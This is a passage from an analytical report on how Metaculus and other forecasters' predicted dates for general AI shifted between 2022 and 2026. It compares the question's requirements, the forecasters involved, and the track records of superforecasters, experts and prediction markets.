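The lines also didn't account for the question's requirements. For the median to be a month away, forecasters would have to believe that one system was about to pass all four tests, including assembling the model Ferrari. Language models could bring the date down from the 2050s to the 2030s by making general AI seem feasible, but bringing it down to the next month would have required a robot dexterous enough to build the model car.

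On 9 October 2025 no system met the four requirements, and the median forecast that month was in 2033. From spring 2023 to December 2026 the forecast date moved about five months earlier per year, a small fraction of either slope.

### The slip to 2033

At the start of 2025, the forecast date was July 2031, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. But the saved page from 22 February shows April 2030, and another reading from early 2025 supports that figure, with a date in the middle of 2030. Either the median fell by 15 months in the first weeks of the year, or Wiblin read the chart at a slightly different point.

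A rapid fall is quite possible. That winter OpenAI had announced o3, one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and Wiblin describes widespread excitement about them. Metaculus was also attracting more people. Its forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater drew over 17,000, more than ten times as many as the year before, and Metaculus (2025) reported daily records for new forecasters. Some of these newcomers may well have tried the site's famous AI question, although the contest had its own questions.

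By 30 October 2025 the median was June 2033, and by late January 2026 it was November 2033. Wiblin calls this a delay of two and a half years. The delay was more than three and a half years when measured from the February reading.

He gives several reasons why people who follow AI became more cautious during 2025:

- Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. They hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work, but the models did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event.
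- More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there weren't enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred.
- The training itself was wasteful. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it might be a millionth as efficient as the older method of training a model to predict the next word.
- The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about runaway AI progress, found that they had left out the growing difficulty of further research. Correcting this moved their own dates back by one to two years.

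These arguments are documented from that time. But Wiblin was explaining the mood among people who work on AI, using the Metaculus date as a measure of it, and he did not ask the forecasters why they had changed their forecasts. He also said he was not very confident in the explanation. Six months later he took back much of the point about thinking time, after an analysis found that the cost of AI work had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human work.

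Part of the slip needs no such explanation, because a forecast should move later as time passes without general AI. The February forecast gave a 25% chance to the 20 months up to October 2026, so it may have given about 10% to the eight months up to October 2025. After those eight months, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have removed that 10% and scaled up the rest. Her new median would be the date by which she had previously given general AI a 55% chance of arriving, probably about a year after April 2030. Disappointment, new people or something else would have to explain the other two years.

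The forecast also became more spread out. Between February and October the lower quartile moved two years later, the median just over three, and the upper quartile more than seven, from April 2038 to June 2045. Regular forecasters might have become less sure that current methods would work, or a minority of newcomers might have expected a very long wait. About 300 of the 1,800 forecasters joined the question during those months, and under the weighting formula they could outweigh everyone who hadn't revised since February.

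A change to the site may also have affected the date. On 18 June 2025, between the 2030 and 2033 readings, Metaculus announced updates to the automatic withdrawal of forecasts. The number of forecasts on the general AI question that lapsed as a result is unknown. The change probably made little difference, because the oldest forecasts had almost no weight. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 also tended to have late dates, so removing them would have moved the median earlier, if at all.

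The edit to the exam requirement also can't explain why the forecast date moved later. The rules still required at least 75% in every subject in early 2025 and no longer did by March 2026, so the edit may have happened while the date was moving. But removing a requirement makes the question's conditions easier to meet, which should have made the forecast date earlier.

### The new closing date

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the question's closing date moved from 2199 to 2080. On the page saved on 15 March 2026, the scale for entering forecasts runs from 2020 to 2079.

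The new limit of 2079 could have shifted the median, depending on how the site handled the probability beyond it. The old scale had an open end, with 1.7% of the probability beyond its upper limit in February 2025. If the new scale is also open, the probability after 2079 goes into a category for later dates. The median then stays where it was, because it depends only on how much of the probability lies before it.

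Cutting off the late dates, however, would move the median earlier. Suppose 10% of the October 2025 forecast lay beyond the new limit, and the site deleted that part and scaled up the rest to total 100%. The new median would be the date by which the original forecast gave a 45% chance, a little over a year before June 2033.

The readings show no isolated jump when the scale changed. The median was June 2033 in late October, November 2033 in January and April 2033 in February. The new scale may have contributed to the seven-month drop between January and February, but the date kept moving earlier in March and April, when the scale was no longer changing. Most of the move later to 2033 came before the change and most of the return to 2030 came after it, so the new scale accounts for at most a small part of the movement.

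The shorter scale may have had a subtler influence on new forecasts. A forecaster drawing a curve on a 180-year scale can easily leave a long tail in the twenty-second century without meaning much by it, whereas on a 60-year scale she has to decide to put probability past the end. This would make the upper quartile earlier and could make the median slightly earlier too, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

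### Back to 2030

Wiblin recorded his account of the pessimism on 29 January 2026. He later called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because opinion had already begun to change. In December, programmers had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete sizable projects with little supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI then released stronger models for such work on the same day in early February. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' written version of the episode with an update from February, reported that experts were shortening their timelines again.

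The median forecast also moved earlier, though less abruptly than the mood changed. It went from November 2033 in January to September 2032 in mid-March and June 2032 in April. Between April and December it moved another 26 months earlier.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence again on 3 July. Useful AI agents had come about a year sooner than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. Anthropic said that its models were speeding up its own research. Its Mythos model had put the company about three months ahead of the previous trend. But he noted that AI was still bad at messy work. For example, an AI running a café in Stockholm had ordered 120 eggs even though the kitchen couldn't cook them.

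On balance he shortened his own timeline by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. The Metaculus median moved three years and seven months earlier between January and December. Metaculus forecasters had five more months of news to respond to, and they were moving against the normal drift toward later dates. Even so, a change more than three times the size of his is large, especially since nearly all the evidence he discussed concerns software and the question requires a robot.

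Newcomers may have contributed less than in 2022, because the number of forecasters rose only from about 1,800 to about 1,900. Many regulars therefore probably revised their dates. This isn't certain, because the figures are rounded and a hundred newcomers could have had up to 70% of the weight if few others were active.

80,000 Hours had warned in February that opinion about AI tends to overshoot. It thought the swing from urgency in February 2025 to relative calm in October had probably gone too far, and that the swing back was probably going too far as well. The Metaculus dates partly fit this description. A forecast left at mid-2031 since spring 2023 would have been within about two and a half years of the median at every later reading in the table.

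The question's page does little to explain why the forecast date moved. It has a list of "key factors", which users propose and vote on. On 6 December 2026 the list included a blog post from 10 November arguing that an explosive speed-up in AI would probably come in 2027 after all. Metaculus labeled the post as something that "hastens" general AI, and it may have persuaded some people. But the page also labeled a collapse in funding for AI companies and a Chinese war with Taiwan as hastening general AI, and reliable AI agents as delaying it. Either many users misunderstood the labels or the site displayed them the wrong way round.

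The number of comments rose by only 36 between mid-March and early December 2026, so most of the people who moved the date from 2032 to 2030 left no public explanation.

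## Why the date is later than the one for weakly general AI

In every known reading since 2022, the forecast date for the weak question has been about three to 15 years earlier than the date for the general AI question. Each question has four requirements, and the two lists match fairly well. The table follows the lists in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post about the two dates.

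| Weak question | General AI question | What the general AI question adds |
|---|---|---|
| A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test | Pictures, audio and perhaps much longer interviews |
| 90% on a robust set of Winograd-type questions | A 90% average on MMLU | Specialist knowledge in dozens of subjects |
| The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% of APPS interview problems at the first try | Working programs and a higher pass mark |
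| All 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembly of a model Ferrari | A robot body and hundreds of physical steps |

The weak question also sets a lower human standard. Under its rules, as a reader quoted them in a comment on Leong's 2023 post, a typical college-educated person should find all four tasks easy. The general AI question only requires that some humans can do each task.

### How the pairs compare

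The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. In the 2018 final, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, four judges questioned four programs and four people by text message. In each of four rounds, each judge had 25 minutes with one program and one person. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and the bronze medalist, Mitsuku, did not come close. Luck also mattered a lot. Even a program that judges couldn't tell from a person would fail to fool at least two of the four about 31% of the time.

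Each program faced 100 minutes of questioning in total. If the two hours in the general AI question are also a total, its test is only 20 minutes longer. If each judge gets two hours, each has almost five times as long. Either way, exchanging pictures and voice notes makes the test harder.

The organizers last held the Loebner Prize contest in 2019, in a different format without judges. Metaculus' separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), ended as "ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI can still resolve because it accepts any test of the same type, but somebody has to hold one.

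A Winograd question tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The cup didn't fit in the drawer because it was too wide", "it" refers to the cup, but if "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" refers to the drawer. Most adults can answer such questions without special knowledge, whereas MMLU includes questions on law and medicine. The difference mattered in 2020 but should matter little now, since the leading models have passed 90% on MMLU.

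The third pair of requirements is less one-sided. The mathematics in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, is at high school level, and a score of 600 out of 800 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. The APPS coding problems are harder. But the weak question requires the system to read the exam from images of the pages and to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A large language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, and developers rarely publish what is in their training data. The general AI question has no such limit, so a current model might meet the coding requirement more easily than the SAT one.

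Of the requirements, the game and the car differ most. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, is hard to learn by trial and error because rewards are far apart. The system has to learn it from the screen and the ordinary controls in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. But a failed jump wastes only a few seconds, and the developer can restart the game at will. A robot that snaps a suspension part needs a new one, and it has to apply the right amount of force, which pressing a button on a game controller doesn't require.

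The rules don't guarantee that weakly general AI will come first. A system could build the car and meet the other three general AI requirements without having played an Atari game. The weak question's limits on training could also keep it open longer than the general AI question. Forecasters evidently think general AI is unlikely to come first.

### The gap since 2022

The October 2022 reading comes from Hadshar, who wrote up a forecasting tournament with its organizers, the Forecasting Research Institute. The March 2023 figures are approximate because Leong gave them as waits of two and ten years.

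| Date of reading | Weak question | General AI question | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | About 15 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 | About 8 |
| January and February 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3.3 |
| Late October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | May 2033 | 5.6 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 |
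| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 |

The most recent pair of dates, in the last row, comes from a list that includes Anthony's weak question. By 6 December, the general AI date on Metaculus had moved almost seven months earlier, to 15 April 2030. If the weak date had not changed, the gap between the two would be just over two and a half years.

The gap between the two dates narrowed until early 2025, widened by more than two years, and then narrowed again. While it widened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved about nine months later than the December 2026 date shown in January. The median for general AI moved 37 months later than the April 2030 date shown in February.

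The forecast date for weakly general AI was just under two years away in January, July and October 2025; the July forecast was 2 May 2027. Meanwhile, the wait for general AI grew from five years to seven and a half. If forecasters had only come to expect slower AI progress overall, both waits should have grown. Either they had become more pessimistic about something that only the general AI question requires, or the two questions had attracted different new forecasters.

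The forecast date for weakly general AI was two years away in March 2023 and still two years away in June 2026, when the forecast on Anthony's question was 23 June 2028. The forecast has therefore been too early so far. This may be partly because forecasters paid more attention to improvements in AI's abilities than to whether anybody would hold a Loebner-style test or train a model on fewer than ten SAT exams.

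### Why the last requirement sets the date

A system must meet every requirement to qualify, so the chance that one will qualify by a given date can't exceed the chance that one will meet the hardest requirement by then.

Suppose AI has already met two of the four requirements, and each of the other two has a 60% chance of being met by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the same advances would meet both, the chance is 60%, which is the highest it can be.

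The median date for meeting all the requirements can also be later than the median date for any single requirement. Suppose each of the two remaining requirements has a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2029, 60% by the end of 2030 and 71% by the end of 2031. The median for each is 2029. If they are independent, the chance that both are met is 25% by the end of 2029, 36% by the end of 2030 and about 50% by the end of 2031, so the median for the pair is 2031, two years later.

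The two remaining requirements in the general AI question, the Turing test and the car, probably fall between these extremes. A better language model would improve conversation and help the robot follow the kit's instructions, but it would do less for the robot's grip on a five-millimeter screw.

The "unified" clause adds another difficulty. Teams in the 2022 tournament discussed it for a similar list of requirements that did not include a robot. One team, quoted by Hadshar, pointed out that probably nobody would aim for exactly those four abilities. The requirements might therefore not be met until a far more capable system had all four as a byproduct, and its developers might not bother to prove that it could finish an Atari game. Another team thought that researchers might choose a different game.

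This argument applies to both Metaculus questions, since the weak one also requires "a single unified software system". That requirement can explain part of the gap between the dates only if it is harder to combine a language model with a robot than with a game-playing system. That seems likely, but a system that learns an Atari game from the screen is also quite different from a chatbot.

### Where the delay comes from

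In October 2025, the Metaculus median for Barnett's stricter Turing test question, which requires expert judges and two-hour conversations, was 10 May 2029. The median for the general AI question was June 2033, four years later. AI had already met the exam requirement and had probably met the coding one, so the gap suggests that forecasters expected the remaining requirement to be met well after the Turing test.

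The four-year difference therefore probably comes from the robot requirement, the unified clause or the time needed to stage a demonstration. Staging is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the 2029 date already includes time to find somebody to run a long Turing test with experts. It could still delay the car demonstration, since no company has much reason to build the car. The unified clause probably adds some time too, but the robot requirement is the most natural explanation.

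The quartiles suggest that this delay is far from certain. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of general AI by 13 October 2028, which implies about 28% by May 2029. The chance that an AI would pass the stricter Turing test by then was 50%. If the same people had made both forecasts, and the two Turing tests were equally hard, the forecasts would imply that a system that had passed by May 2029 had a 56% chance (28 ÷ 50) of also having met the other requirements. In the remaining 44% of cases, the wait could be very long, since the upper quartile for general AI was June 2045.

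But they were not the same people. Only 175 had forecast on the stricter Turing test, compared with about 1,800 on general AI. Under the Metaculus weighting formula, the newest 17 or so forecasts on the Turing test would have half the total weight if all 175 still stood, so a few people changing their forecasts could move the 2029 date by a year or more.

The stricter Turing test can also be text-only. If forecasters expected pictures and audio to be difficult for AI, part of the four-year difference comes from the Turing test requirement rather than the robot requirement.

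### Superintelligence before general AI

Critics have long complained that the gap contradicts other forecasts on the same site. In the winter of 2022–23, the forecast date was 2038 for general AI and about 11 years earlier for weakly general AI. One reader found this hard to reconcile with a forecast that superintelligence would arrive about ten months after the first AGI. Together, the forecasts seemed to put superintelligence a decade before general AI, even though an AI that far surpasses people should be able to meet every requirement for general AI.

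The objection relies on *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a Metaculus question about the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared the question's median, then 25.82 months, with the gap of about 57 months between the forecast dates for weakly general AI and general AI. In late October 2025, the median was 32.6 months and the gap was about 68 months. Adding 32.6 months to the date for weakly general AI gives June 2030 for superintelligence, almost three years before the date for general AI.

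The conflict has since become much smaller. The latest two dates were 38 months apart, and the median wait for superintelligence was 28.1 months, a difference of about ten months.

The forecasts would be consistent if the ten months to superintelligence were counted from *general* AI, which would arrive in 2038, with superintelligence following in 2039. But the title of casens's question says "(weak) AGI", so this explanation applies only to forecasters who overlooked the word "weak", as some may have. The forum poster had studied the question and was still unsure which definition of weak AGI it used.

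In August 2025, Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) had a median forecast of 1.3 years until AGI, from 41 forecasters. That seems inconsistent with a gap of more than five years between the weak and general dates, since the weak question also requires a silver-level Turing test. But the Turing test question opened in May 2020, three months before the general AI question, so "AGI" in its title probably meant something closer to the weak question's requirements.

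A superintelligent program might exist for years before anyone had a robot hand good enough to assemble the model car. This explanation works well for Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which concerns a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. An oracle doesn't need hands, so the median of 19.1 months in early 2025 was compatible with a much later date for general AI.

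The reply is weaker for superintelligence in general. If a system has to surpass people at physical tasks to count as superintelligent, it must be able to build a model car. If it doesn't have to, it could still help engineers design better hands and write the software to control them. Manufacturing and testing might take a year or two, but hardly ten. Its developers could also avoid the wait by credibly stating that the system could build the car with suitable hardware.

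**Medians don't subtract.** A reader of the forum post pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians, even for one perfectly consistent person. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Superintelligence | Wait from weak AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 3 years |
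| Middle | 2027 | 2033 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Late | 2034 | 2036 | 2037 | 3 years |

Her median dates are 2027 for weakly general AI and 2033 for general AI, six years apart. Her median wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence is only three years, even though superintelligence comes after general AI in every future. So the Metaculus figures don't strictly contradict each other.

The example works only if the longest wait comes in the middle future, though, which is an odd pattern. More plausibly, if weakly general AI is slow to arrive, the later steps will be slow too. In that case, subtracting the medians gives the correct wait, and general AI should come before superintelligence on the published figures as well. This reply could explain a ten-month difference more easily than one of almost three years.

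As of October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast on general AI and 332 on superintelligence, so more than four-fifths of the general AI forecasters had not answered the superintelligence question. People who choose to forecast how soon superintelligence will follow may well be those who expect it to follow quickly. The two medians could therefore be inconsistent even if each person's forecasts were consistent.

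Even people who answered both questions may have updated only one. Metaculus has thousands of questions, but around 2022 only 601 users had more than 1,000 points, and one user had reached exactly 1,000 with forecasts on just six questions. A trader in a prediction market could make money by correcting the inconsistency, but a Metaculus user can only enter her own forecasts and hope others do the same. This seems the best explanation for most of the conflict, although confirming it would require the individual forecasts.

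Some people may also forecast whatever they call AGI without checking the question's requirements. In March 2023, a reader of Leong's post asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had described GPT-4 as showing "sparks" of AGI. Another reader replied that the question was about its listed criteria. The designer Andy Matuschak has called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", while noting that Metaculus has stronger criteria. Someone who shared his view and judged only by the question's title would have said that weakly general AI had already arrived.

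This habit could produce a gap between the two dates even if the requirements were identical, because "weakly general" sounds easier than "general". It could also produce the conflict over superintelligence, if people who read "AGI" there imagine a more powerful system than the weak question requires. One possible test is to compare forecasts before and after Metaculus renamed the weak question, which once had "artificial general intelligence" in its title. If the date moved later when Metaculus added "weakly", or earlier when it removed the old phrase, and the requirements stayed the same, some forecasters were responding to the title rather than the requirements. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

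## What other forecasters said when asked a similar question

On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. On the same day, a group of forecasters with excellent records finished four months of work that included forecasting an easier version of the question, which didn't require a robot. Their median for that version was 2060.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

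The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that settled within two years. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate, or threats to humanity more broadly, so only some of them knew much about AI.

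Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams to compare their reasoning and revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team read what the other teams had written and revised again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that used the results.

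Forecasts about 2060 are hard to reward, because few people will work harder now for a small prize in 38 years. The institute set money aside to pay for accuracy on questions that would settle by 2024 or 2030. For longer-run questions it used "reciprocal scoring", in which a participant predicts what other superforecasters or experts will say without seeing their answers. The closer she gets, the more she earns. If she expects those people to reason well, her best strategy is to work out the right answer.

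Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would resolve soon. They paid 500 people for accuracy, paid another 500 for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the rest no incentive. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But short-term questions can't show whether the method works over decades, when the superforecasters may be wrong. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a participant warns that the scoring encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words, but adds that the incentives may have been too weak to do much good or harm.

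The organizers based their "advanced AI" question on the Metaculus ones. They kept the unified system and the Turing test, exam and coding requirements, but replaced assembling the model Ferrari with learning *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game from the weak question, in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The table gives the results reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) and the Metaculus medians for the same day.

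| Forecasters | Question | Number who answered | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Advanced AI | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | Advanced AI | 23 or 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts only | Advanced AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Weak question | – | 2028 | – |
| Metaculus users | General AI question | – | 2040 | – |

Each participant gave the dates by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of advanced AI, and the table shows the median answer for each. The ranges therefore show how unsure a typical forecaster was, not how much the forecasters disagreed with each other.

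Fewer than half of the superforecasters answered the question, and there were only nine AI experts, so replacing two or three of them could have moved their median by years. The experts were also an unusual group. About 500 people applied to the tournament, and the institute chose those whose publications or work history qualified them. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also pointed out that many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and that about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

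The participant who wrote the account joined as a superforecaster and did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though each participant met only a small fraction of the others.

### Who was asked and what they were asked

As Hadshar points out, the tournament's requirements are harder than the weak question's and easier than the general AI question's. Metaculus users would therefore presumably have given them a date between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was 20 to 32 years later. Replacing the robot requirement with an Atari game could explain a difference of at most 12 years, the gap between the two Metaculus medians, and it should have made the tournament's date earlier. The difference in forecasters therefore affected the date more than dropping the robot did.

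The experts' date was between six and 18 years later than the one Metaculus users would have given, so the comparison between those two groups is inconclusive. But the experts and superforecasters answered the same question and had access to each other's arguments for months, and their medians were still 14 years apart.

One team of superforecasters wrote that its question, which didn't require a robot, was easier than the Metaculus one, whose median was then 2043, and that Metaculus users would presumably give an earlier date for it. The team's members still chose later dates because they thought Metaculus users underestimated how hard it would be for one system to do several different things well.

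Forecasts differed more when the definition changed more substantially. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. The median answer was 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. The same superforecasters had given advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060. Forecasters evidently thought a system could pass all four tests long before AI could do everybody's job.

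The survey also suggests that some of the answers were not very firm. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance of arising by 2070, two years before the 50 years were up.

### The arguments for early and late dates

Participants who expected advanced AI soon mainly cited recent progress, such as language models, image generators, and Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gato was mediocre at many of its tasks, but it showed that one network could learn very different skills. Some participants thought that larger models and more data would be enough to produce advanced AI. They also noted that researchers had been reaching milestones sooner than expected.

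Forecasters who expected a long wait doubted that bigger models would be enough without new ideas. They thought even the best systems were still specialists, and that two hours with hostile judges would expose this. They also pointed to about 75 years of failed predictions about AI, including some of Ray Kurzweil's for 2019. According to the participant, many superforecasters suspected the latest advances were more of the same hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

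Some forecasters allowed for the possibility that advanced AI would never arrive. If there is a more than 5% chance that a disaster ends human progress first, then there is no date by which advanced AI has a 95% chance of arriving. This may have pushed the upper end of the ranges later, but it would have had much less effect on a median of 2060.

Both sides also used Metaculus as evidence. One team cited the site's recent shift to an earlier AGI date as a reason to expect AI sooner, and a member argued for deferring to the site because of its good record. Others thought Metaculus was too optimistic about technology. The tournament is therefore not a fully independent check on Metaculus, although the superforecasters clearly did not copy its date.

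The participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of them might have given earlier dates in December.

### Samotsvety's forecast

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record, made its forecast after ChatGPT came out. Its members met on 21 January 2023 at the request of the research group Epoch AI and gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

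Samotsvety based its definition on Metaculus's adversarial Turing test, with no exam, coding or robot requirement. AGI would arrive when someone developed a system that could pass such a test against a person who was better informed than 95% of the population and could consult experts. At least half of the judges had to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the confederates. With five confederates, the AI would have to outrank two, whereas Barnett's 2022 rule requires it to outrank only one. Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter, because a clever judge might still identify an AI long after it had become hugely valuable.

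The percentages are averages of eight people's forecasts, which ranged from 20% to 40% for 2030. The year by which each person gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Two of the eight gave no year for a 90% chance because they thought a catastrophe might well prevent AGI.

The average of 2041 is 19 years earlier than the superforecasters' median in the tournament, even though Samotsvety's members also had good records, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that settled within a year. The gap may be partly because Samotsvety required only one test instead of four, and because its members had seen ChatGPT. It may also reflect who took part, since the group warned that the forecasters most interested in AI might have been the most likely to participate. Samotsvety's estimate had also moved earlier since its previous public forecast, which gave a 32% chance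 by late 2042.

### Manifold and the expected year

In April 2026, the copy of the general AI question on the play-money site Manifold had 23 traders and showed 2036, four years later than that month's Metaculus median of June 2032. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups of forecasters disagreed, because Manifold displays the *expected* year, which is an average of the possible years weighted by their probabilities, rather than the median.

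A very late date can raise an average by years without changing the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036 or 2056. Her median is 2032, the middle year, and her expected year, the average, is 2036.4. If she changes 2056 to 2096, her expected year rises to 2044.4 while her median stays at 2032.

This forecaster would match both sites in April 2026, so their forecasts may be consistent. Forecasts of new technology usually have this shape, because an invention can be many decades late but only a few years early. Samotsvety's eight dates were skewed in the same way, with an average of 2041 and a median of 2038, because two members chose 2050 and 2060.

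The copy of the general AI question is weak evidence because it has only 23 traders, so one confident trader could move it a long way. About 1,100 traders have bet on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which is about the year in which an AI exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The market uses Barnett's 2022 question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet as models for the test.

Its traders had the same confusion. One noticed that the market's headline showed 2031, although the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. Another explained that the headline was a weighted average.

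The last year on the scale also affects the average. In *AGI When?*, traders treat 2049 as "2049 or later", so somebody who expects AGI in 2090 counts as expecting it in 2049. In the five-year example, this rule would change 2056 to 2049 and lower the expected year from 2036.4 to 2035. The median would again stay the same. The copy of the general AI question runs to 2100, so its average can reflect much later dates.

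The *AGI When?* page has also displayed an expected year of 2046, at an unknown date. That figure is hard to believe and could be a display error. If traders had put all their probability on either 2030 or the final option, "2049 or later", they would have needed to put 84% on the final option to produce it. That would be a very large change from the 62% that traders had put on the years before 2030.

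### How the forecasters have done since

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the chance each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
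|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the exam dataset | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The MMLU result is the most relevant, because the general AI question uses the same dataset. The superforecasters were badly wrong about how soon AI would do well on it. That doesn't by itself make 2060 wrong, since meeting one requirement early brings the overall date forward only if forecasters had expected that requirement to be one of the last met.

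Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy technology. The typical participant did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the group medians were much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

That comparison did not include Metaculus users, but an earlier one did. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI's scores on several benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted events happened. Superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most.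 After a year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

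Todd also checked one of his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel, where he was more optimistic than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

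These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' late dates. But they are only indirect evidence about the general AI question, mainly because none of them involves a robot, and nearly all concern mathematics, coding, exams or reading, where AI has improved fastest. A forecaster who underestimated FrontierMath scores by a factor of three may still be right about when a machine will be able to fit a spring over a model exhaust pipe. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so they were not too cautious about everything.

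The mistakes are also not fully independent. A forecaster who in 2022 didn't expect language models to improve much would have been wrong about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY for the same reason, so her three bad forecasts would be evidence of only one misjudgment.

Early scoring can also make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. A question about when AI will win an Olympiad gold medal can settle in 2025 only if AI wins one by then. If AI had been slower than the forecasters expected, the question would still be open and their excessive optimism would not have been counted. This matters less for benchmark scores, because researchers can check them on a fixed date, however high or low they are.

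Accuracy over two or three years also does not clearly carry over to longer periods. The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. That finding concerns danger rather than dates, but it is a reason not to assume that the best short-term forecasters have the best long-term views.

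The tournament's question may provide better evidence within a few years. The typical superforecaster gave advanced AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, while the typical expert gave it the same chance before 2029. If one system meets the four requirements in the early 2030s, the superforecasters' dates will have been far too late. The tournament's list is almost the same as the one Metaculus uses, but the result would not show whether Metaculus users were right about the robot.

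## Whether meeting the requirements would show general intelligence

Some critics say that a system could meet all four requirements without being generally intelligent, and others say that a very powerful system could fail to meet them. Both can be right, just as people who are dangerous in snow can pass a driving test and good drivers who can't parallel park can fail it.

### Training for the test

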